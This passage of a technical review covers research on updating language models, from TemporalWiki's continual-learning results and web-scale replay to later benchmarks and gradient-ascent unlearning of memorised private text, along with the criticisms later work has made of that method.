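| K-Adapter | 2 | 319 (340 / 297) | 332 (327 / 338) | 329 (325 / 333) | 354 (334 / 375) |

Training on the differences alone beat training on full snapshots in three of the four months. But full snapshots were a weak baseline, with an average perplexity of 388 over the four months, the same as the initial model without updates. Both versions were trained on the changed sentences the same number of times. In a full snapshot, though, those sentences make up less than a tenth of the text, and the model had already been trained on most of the rest. Jang and colleagues think the unchanged text interfered with learning the changes.

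In their abstract, Jang and colleagues report "12 times less computational cost", which compares 24 hours of training on a full snapshot with two hours for K-Adapter or LoRA. Plain difference training was almost 10 times faster than full-snapshot training, RecAdam was six times faster, and Mix-Review, which also trains on old text, was four times faster.

K-Adapter was the steadiest method and beat training on full snapshots on unchanged facts every month. Mix-Review did best in December, although in October it had been no better than the initial model. It probably did better here than with T5 in CKL partly because it replayed text the model had actually trained on, the August Wikipedia snapshot.

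Two of the paper's statements don't match these numbers. Jang and colleagues write that all four methods equalled or beat plain difference training on changed facts. But LoRA did worse every month, and K-Adapter did worse in three months out of four, though by less than two points in October. Only RecAdam did better every month. Jang and colleagues also write that plain difference training got steadily worse on unchanged facts as updates accumulated, but its best score on them came in December.

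RecAdam's lead is odd, because its penalty fades early in the run here too. RecAdam and plain difference training had similar perplexities on the changed Wikipedia text, yet they are 41 points apart on September's probes. Jang and colleagues report one score for each method and month, so it is hard to know how much of this gap is due to chance.

### Perplexity and correct answers

The perplexities are so high partly because the probes aren't proper sentences. Jang and colleagues therefore also light-tuned the models on 500 other triples in the same format, which lowered perplexities to between 105 and 177. Difference training still beat full snapshots in September and October, but now lost by 10 points in November and 13 in December. Its perplexity on unchanged facts now rose with every update, from 121 to 145, while that of full snapshots stayed between 105 and 124. K-Adapter did better,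 beating full snapshots or coming within a point of them every month.

Jang and colleagues trust the first set of scores more, because the second depends heavily on which 500 triples the models train on. But the second set raises the possibility that the damage from difference training builds up, and four updates are too few to show whether it does.

The models rarely produced the right answer. After light-tuning, no F1 score exceeded 7.5 out of 100 on unchanged facts or 4.5 on changed ones. F1 also ranked the methods differently than perplexity did. On changed facts, LoRA came first or second every month by F1, although its perplexity was worse than plain difference training's every month. The TemporalWiki results are therefore evidence about which way the probabilities moved, but only weak evidence about which facts a user could get from the model.

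Jang and colleagues also used the probes to measure temporal misalignment, the mismatch between the date of a model's training text and the date of the test. They tested each month's models on the changed facts of every month. Models trained on differences generally did best when the two dates matched, and K-Adapter lost less than plain training when they didn't. With full snapshots, matching the dates mattered little, and scores depended mostly on how many updates the model had received.

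### Does the advice hold for the wider web?

In a February talk, *Updating Language Models*, Jang (2023) turned these results into general advice. Jang recommended that anyone with a frequently updated source, "e.g. Wikipedia, Common Crawl", train on the differences rather than the entire new snapshot, and add a continual learning method if possible. TemporalWiki provides no evidence about Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

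The advice may not carry over. Öncel and colleagues credit repeated pages with limiting forgetting. They kept these pages in their training text partly because the developers of FineWeb, a dataset built from Common Crawl, had found that removing duplicates across crawls left lower-quality text, with more adverts and incoherent lists of keywords.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested the question more directly in *TiC-LM*, a benchmark that contains 114 monthly Common Crawl releases from May 2013 to July 2024. In one experiment, they removed text from each month's data if it had appeared earlier in the same ten-month window. This slightly improved the models on Wikipedia text but made them clearly worse on the documentation of NumPy, a programming library. Li and colleagues suspect that the web has too little text about code for a model to do without the repeats.

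TiC-LM also includes a longer version of TemporalWiki, with 61 monthly tests from 2014 to 2024. Wikimedia keeps only about four months of old snapshots, so Li and colleagues got the rest from the Internet Archive, which is missing some months. They found that the original TemporalWiki's parsing rules were unreliable on older Wikidata files, and that Wikidata covers only part of Wikipedia and doesn't always match it in date. They also found that run-together triples such as "Florida State Seminoles women's basketball instance of basketball team" are unlike the text a model normally processes.

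For their main results, Li and colleagues therefore dropped the triples and measured perplexity on names in changed and unchanged Wikipedia passages. They also wrote fill-in-the-blank questions, but their models scored too low to show clear trends, much as GPT-2 had on Jang's F1 test.

### Replaying old text

Li and colleagues trained models with three billion parameters on the first month of web text and then updated them 113 times. When replaying old text, they gave the current month $t$ a share $\alpha$ of the training tokens and divided the rest equally, so that each earlier month got

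$$\frac{1-\alpha}{t-1}.$$

With $\alpha = 1/2$, half of the text is always new. With $\alpha = 1/t$, every month gets the same share, so by the hundredth month only 1% is new. For comparison, the researchers retrained a model from scratch about every two years, which took 2.6 times as much computation in total.

The table shows their scores converted to percentages above or below the perplexity of a model trained from scratch on all the months together.

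| Training | Earlier web pages | Current web pages | Earlier NumPy documentation | Earlier PyTorch documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | +8.5% | −1.1% | +5.5% | −2.0% |
| Half new, half old | +0.7% | +0.7% | +2.9% | +2.0% |
| Equal share for every month | +0.1% | +4.5% | +3.6% | +11.2% |
| Retraining every two years | −0.3% | +3.8% | +0.8% | +3.6% |

Replay almost eliminated forgetting of old web pages but made learning new ones somewhat harder. It also made the documentation for PyTorch, another programming library, harder to learn, because PyTorch dates only from 2016 and replay filled the training text with pages from before it existed. When Li and colleagues also lowered the learning rate from month to month, half-and-half replay did about as well on web pages as repeated retraining.

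Replay mattered less for facts in Wikipedia. On unchanged passages, lowering the learning rate without any replay reduced forgetting more than half-and-half replay did at the usual rate. Performance on a given month's Wikipedia text often peaked years after the model had trained on that month's crawl, so later crawls must have repeated many of the same facts. This fits Öncel and colleagues' explanation. It also means that training only on differences removes the protection against forgetting that ordinary web text provides by repeating facts.

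Li and colleagues left out adapters because they considered them not directly applicable to more than 100 updates. K-Adapter's lead in TemporalWiki remains untested over such a long series.

Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *When to Review*, also used sentence differences between Wikipedia snapshots as training text. TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, fell from 54.3% to 11.7% accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the old text. When a fifth of the training text was old material picked at random, the model scored 25.2%. A method borrowed from flashcard software raised this to 49.0% with the same target share of old text. The method gives every passage a review date, and passages that the model predicts well return at increasingly long intervals.

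These results should be read with some caution. If the questions have four options, like the exam-style test they imitate, guessing would score 25%, so a model at 11.7% has probably stopped answering in the right format. The flashcard method's score also varied strangely with the share of old text. It was 49.6% with a 20% share but only about 23.5% with 5% or 35%.

Training only on differences lowered a larger Llama model's score much less, from 50.2% to 43.0%. Random replay recovered part of that drop, but the model's score on school mathematics problems fell to 6.8%, compared with 38.8% without replay and 77.6% before the update. Atreya and colleagues trained one model per method, so this may be due to chance in a single run.

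*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that developers without access to the old text can use text generated by the model instead.

### Newer tests that renew themselves

The monthly test sets that Jang and colleagues published have become dated, and the benchmark stays current only if someone keeps running the program that generates them. Atreya and colleagues included TemporalWiki among their tests in 2026, but the training data of their larger model runs to December 2023, two years past TemporalWiki's last month. The facts that TemporalWiki labels "changed" had therefore changed well before that model's training data ended.

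*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) describes a rebuilt version, TempWiki, made from four snapshots between November 2025 and February 2026. The paper tests Qwen3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model, on facts that changed and facts that stayed the same. Most of the methods that alter the weights trained directly on 500 changed facts per update, written as questions and answers. The best of them, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, ended only 1.6 points above the model without this training on average. The F1 score on stable facts fell from about 30 to 15 with a method that keeps the model close to its own previous outputs, which should have protected those facts.

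Choi (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Scores*, avoided many false changes by using only Wikidata facts with a recorded start date, 4,739 of them over 24 months. Choi compared two schedules for training LoRA matrices. One replayed all earlier facts every month, and the other replayed them every six months, with small updates in between. After 23 months, monthly replay led by 4.9 percentage points. A month later, just after the other schedule's full replay, it trailed by 13.1. With larger LoRA matrices, monthly replay led by about nine points on average over the two years. Mix-Review's win in TemporalWiki comes from a single month and a single setting, so it could change just as easily under different conditions. In Choi's experiments, a retrieval system answered 99.9% of the questions about updated facts without any training, though accuracy on unrelated trivia fell by five points.

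Many of the newer self-renewing tests are designed for systems that can look things up. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) compares Wikidata snapshots much as TemporalWiki does, but turns the differences into questions that a model should need to search to answer. *OKBench* (2025) generates multiple-choice questions from the day's news on demand. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a test for search agents, is due to be renewed only once a year, because suitable new facts are scarce and the questions are expensive to generate. At each renewal, the strongest models available will try the old questions without web access, and any question that most of them get right will be dropped.

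## Knowledge unlearning: deleting text that a model has memorised

Neither benchmark tests whether a model has forgotten an outdated fact. On UpdatedLAMA, Jang and colleagues scored only the new answer, so the results don't show how often a model still gave the old one. TemporalWiki takes its test facts from the newer Wikidata snapshot, so it doesn't test facts that editors deleted. Where a new fact replaced an old one, it measures perplexity only on the new one. Jang and colleagues leave deletion to future work, which they suggest could use the errors and misinformation that Wikipedia's volunteers remove.

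### Do old answers survive an update?

In *Carpe Diem*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether models gave outdated answers. Their benchmark, EvolvingQA, covers six monthly Wikipedia updates from March to August 2023. Where an edit changed a fact, GPT-3.5 wrote a question with an outdated answer and an updated one. The example question in its instructions was where Alaska would rank among the world's largest countries if it were independent. An edit had changed the answer from 16th to 17th.

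Kim and colleagues used a T5 model the same size as CKL's. They trained it on all of Wikipedia as of February 2023, then on each month's changed passages. Before each test, they fine-tuned it briefly on questions about unchanged facts. The table shows the August results. The first two columns give exact match with the outdated and updated answers, and the third gives how often the model assigned a higher probability to the outdated one.

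| Model | Outdated answer | Updated answer | Prefers outdated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 2.65 | 2.33 | 53.5% |
| Plain training | 2.10 | 2.05 | 52.4% |
| K-Adapter | 2.58 | 2.70 | 51.7% |
| LoRA | 2.55 | 2.54 | 52.4% |
| Retrieval | 4.28 | 21.33 | – |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the models fail to forget outdated knowledge, but the model had apparently learned few of the outdated facts to begin with. Even before the updates, it preferred the outdated answer only 53.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The results are stronger evidence that six months of updates taught the model almost nothing about edited facts. The retrieval system's score shows that the questions can be answered, though Kim and colleagues note that many of them repeat the wording of the source passage, which makes the passage easy to find.

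They also measured the gradient for each passage, which determines how far a training step moves the weights. Gradients were much smaller for edited passages than for new ones. Kim and colleagues think this is because an edited passage closely resembles the version the model has already seen; in the Alaska sentence, for example, only one word differs. Numbers and dates were the hardest facts to update, with exact match near zero in every month.

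### Raising the loss on chosen text

*Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) treats deletion as a privacy problem. Language models can reproduce names, phone numbers and other personal details from their training text. In 2021 the South Korean chatbot Iruda generated real people's home addresses and bank account numbers, which led to a lawsuit under the country's privacy law. The right to be forgotten lets people have their personal information deleted, and Jang and colleagues take this to include information stored in a model's weights.

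Two existing remedies were cleaning the training data and training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the model. Jang and colleagues object that both would require retraining for every new request. They add that software can't reliably find private information in advance, because what counts as private depends on the context and the person.

Their own method starts from the exact text to be deleted, a sequence of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, and uses the ordinary training loss:

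$$\mathcal{L}_{UL}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Ordinary training lowers this loss, while unlearning changes the weights $\theta$ to raise it, which makes the text less probable. With a learning rate of $\eta$, each step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{UL}(\theta).$$

The unlearning method, gradient ascent, is continual pretraining with the sign of the loss reversed. The only data it needs is the text to be deleted. The loss has no term that protects other knowledge or specifies what the model should produce instead.

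### When does a sequence count as forgotten?

Jang and colleagues used two measures. Extraction likelihood (EL) tests how much of a text the model reproduces when it is given the beginning. The model receives the first few tokens and writes a continuation, and the score is the share of the continuation's $n$-token runs that also occur in the real remainder. The test repeats this for prefixes of different lengths and averages the results:

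$$\mathrm{EL}_n(x)=\frac{1}{T-n}\sum_{t=1}^{T-n}\mathrm{Overlap}_n\big(f_\theta(x_{<t}),\,x_{\ge t}\big).$$

Here $f_\theta(x_{<t})$ is the model's continuation and $x_{\ge t}$ is the real one. Jang and colleagues set $n$ to 10, so only runs of ten matching tokens count. Memorisation accuracy (MA) is the percentage of positions at which the model's most probable next token is correct.

Jang and colleagues count a sequence as forgotten when its EL and MA scores are both no higher than the model's averages on 10,000 passages it has never seen. For the largest model, these thresholds were 5.53% for EL and 34.02% for MA. The MA threshold is much higher because many words in ordinary text are easy to predict.

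When Jang and his colleagues deleted several sequences together, they compared the group's average with the threshold, so the group could pass even if one person's details were still easy to extract.

### Results for 32 sequences

The experiments used GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a large text collection. Jang and colleagues drew 32 sequences at random from a set of 15,000, each 200 tokens long, that other researchers had identified as fairly easy to extract. They unlearned the 32 until they met the threshold, and repeated this with five different samples. The table shows averages before and after unlearning.

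| Model size | EL | MA | Accuracy on nine tasks | Dialogue score (F1) | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 30.9 → 1.0 | 77.4 → 27.4 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 | 17.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 67.6 → 1.9 | 92.2 → 30.4 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 70.4 → 1.6 | 93.4 → 31.0 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 | 10.8 |

The larger models had memorised more, but they forgot it in fewer passes and with less damage. Unlearning took about four million times less computation than training a model of similar size from scratch. Jang and colleagues also compared GPT-Neo with OPT, a family of models trained on text with duplicates removed. The 2.7-billion-parameter OPT had an EL of 25.6% on the same sequences, well above the unlearned model's 1.6%. OPT's training text differed in other ways, so the comparison gives only a rough estimate of the effect of removing duplicates.

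Jang and colleagues report that unlearning sometimes improved a model, by up to 10.1 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. These gains come from the best individual runs, and the effect of unlearning depends on which sequences are deleted. The smallest model scored 37.6% on LAMBADA before unlearning. In five separate runs that each deleted 32 sequences, it ended at 42.3%, 17.1%, 45.6%, 2.6% and 44.5%.

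Unlearning caused damage that appears in perplexity but mostly not in the task scores. On general text from the Pile, perplexity rose from 10.4 to 17.9 for the largest model and from 17.8 to 578 for the smallest. Jang and colleagues think gradient ascent spreads probability more evenly over the vocabulary but mostly leaves the most likely token unchanged. They therefore consider perplexity a poor measure of a model's general ability after unlearning, although it was their main measure in TemporalWiki. Their explanation fits the largest model better than the smallest, which also lost most of its ability to hold a conversation.

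The paper's examples show what the model generates in place of the deleted text. Given the first half of a list of a publisher's addresses, the original 1.3-billion-parameter model completed it perfectly. After unlearning, it added one web address and then produced disconnected phrases about "levels". In another example, the model kept repeating a sentence about working on an art project.

The loss of accuracy also depended on the type of text. When Jang and colleagues unlearned eight sequences at a time, with ten passes each, average accuracy fell by 0.4 points for lists of email addresses and by 4.5 points for patent descriptions. They suggest that structured text is safer to delete than ordinary prose. If so, unlearning would be less suited to removing outdated facts, which news articles and encyclopedias mostly state in prose.

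### All at once or in chunks

Deleting 128 sequences at once did much more harm. The largest model's average accuracy fell from 52.3% to 44.4%, and individual runs ranged from 34.8% to 50.2%. When Jang and colleagues split the same 128 sequences into four chunks and unlearned them one chunk at a time, average accuracy barely fell. In the CKL experiments, by contrast, splitting the news into two batches had increased the damage to old knowledge.

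Earlier chunks stayed forgotten, and later ones took only one or two passes to unlearn. Jang and colleagues suggest that the sequences may resemble one another, so that unlearning some makes the rest easier to unlearn. If so, the method is less precise than its description implies, because deleting one chunk also weakens the model's memory of text that nobody has yet asked to have deleted.

### How unlearning relates to the two benchmarks

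The unlearning paper divides research on memorisation into work that treats memorised text as a threat to privacy and work that treats it as knowledge a model can use to answer questions. Jang and colleagues place both of their benchmarks in the second group.

In the February 2023 talk *Updating Language Models*, Jang presented all three papers in a row, then a fourth on a different subject. This suggests that Jang saw adding, replacing and deleting knowledge as parts of one programme. But the slides on unlearning, like the paper, give privacy as the reason for deleting text and don't mention outdated facts.

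Unlearning targets an exact wording, while the benchmarks test facts that can be worded in many ways. Suppose a developer made a model unlearn a news report that places Ronaldo at Juventus. The model may have learned the same fact from thousands of other pages, so it could still answer "Juventus". Its EL could still be zero, because the answer is much shorter than ten tokens. Jang and colleagues didn't test their method on outdated facts, or on the sentences deleted from Wikipedia that they had suggested using in the TemporalWiki paper.

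### How researchers now judge gradient ascent

Gradient ascent became a standard baseline for unlearning, but researchers now rarely recommend it in its plain form. The main problem is that it has no natural end. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that the loss has no upper limit, since $-\log p$ keeps growing as $p$ approaches zero. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) adds that the push doesn't weaken either. If $z$ is the score that the network gives the correct token before converting scores to probabilities, then

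$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z}=1-p.$$

This quantity shrinks in ordinary training as $p$ rises towards 1, so learning slows down by itself. In gradient ascent $p$ falls towards 0, and the updates are strongest once the text is already improbable. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* leaves plain gradient ascent out of its comparison of 14 methods because the method leaves the model producing noise.

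Jang and colleagues avoided this by stopping at their threshold. Their results are consistent with *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025), which reports that gradient ascent often works on small datasets over a few passes but is liable to ruin a model if it continues for long. A good stopping point is hard to find. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) reports that gradient ascent on image classifiers usually either broke the model or hardly changed it.

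Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, found similar instability in language models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama 2 on collections that included company emails, then unlearned some of the text. Gradient ascent did about as well as the best method when the private details were phone numbers, but it badly damaged the models when the details were email domains. In some settings, two passes broke a model. Wei and colleagues call gradient ascent "not a reliable LLM unlearning solution".

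Wei and colleagues also criticise the usual practice, which they attribute to Jang and colleagues among others, of choosing the text to delete at random. Random samples rarely include unusual records, which models tend to memorise more strongly. To test this, they changed the area codes in some emails to one that was very rare in the data. Gradient ascent reduced GPT-2's score on one measure of privacy leakage from 0.283 to 0.140 for these emails and from 0.190 to 0.089 for the originals, where zero would match a model retrained without them. It removed about half of the leakage in both cases, so the altered emails leaked more afterwards mainly because they had leaked more to begin with.

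Wei and colleagues treat forgetting too much as a privacy failure because, like forgetting too little, it distinguishes the model from one that never saw the text. Jang's threshold sets no lower limit. In one run with a single sequence, the largest model's MA fell to 3.0%, compared with an average of 34% for unseen text.

Newer methods try to control the push away from unwanted text. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) adds safe answers for the model to learn while it forgets. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) first trains the model to memorise the unwanted text more strongly, then moves the weights in the opposite direction. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) gives each example less weight as its probability falls. A survey by Xu, Du and colleagues, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), reports that NPO balances forgetting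 and general ability better than plain gradient ascent on a test with invented authors. *Unlearners Can Lie*, however, groups NPO with gradient ascent as a cause of severe damage.

Researchers also now expect stronger evidence of unlearning. Xu and colleagues distinguish removing information from suppressing an output, and note that exact matching misses content that a model can still express in other words. EL and MA have the same weakness because both depend on the original wording. In the strict sense, unlearning succeeds only if the resulting model is statistically indistinguishable from one retrained without the text, and no finite set of prompts can establish this. Deleting text from the weights also doesn't remove copies in a search index or a chatbot's saved memory.

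Xu and colleagues apply a similar standard to methods that replace one fact with another. A replacement counts as removal only to the extent that someone has tested the model for the old fact, and UpdatedLAMA and TWiki-Probes don't include such a test.
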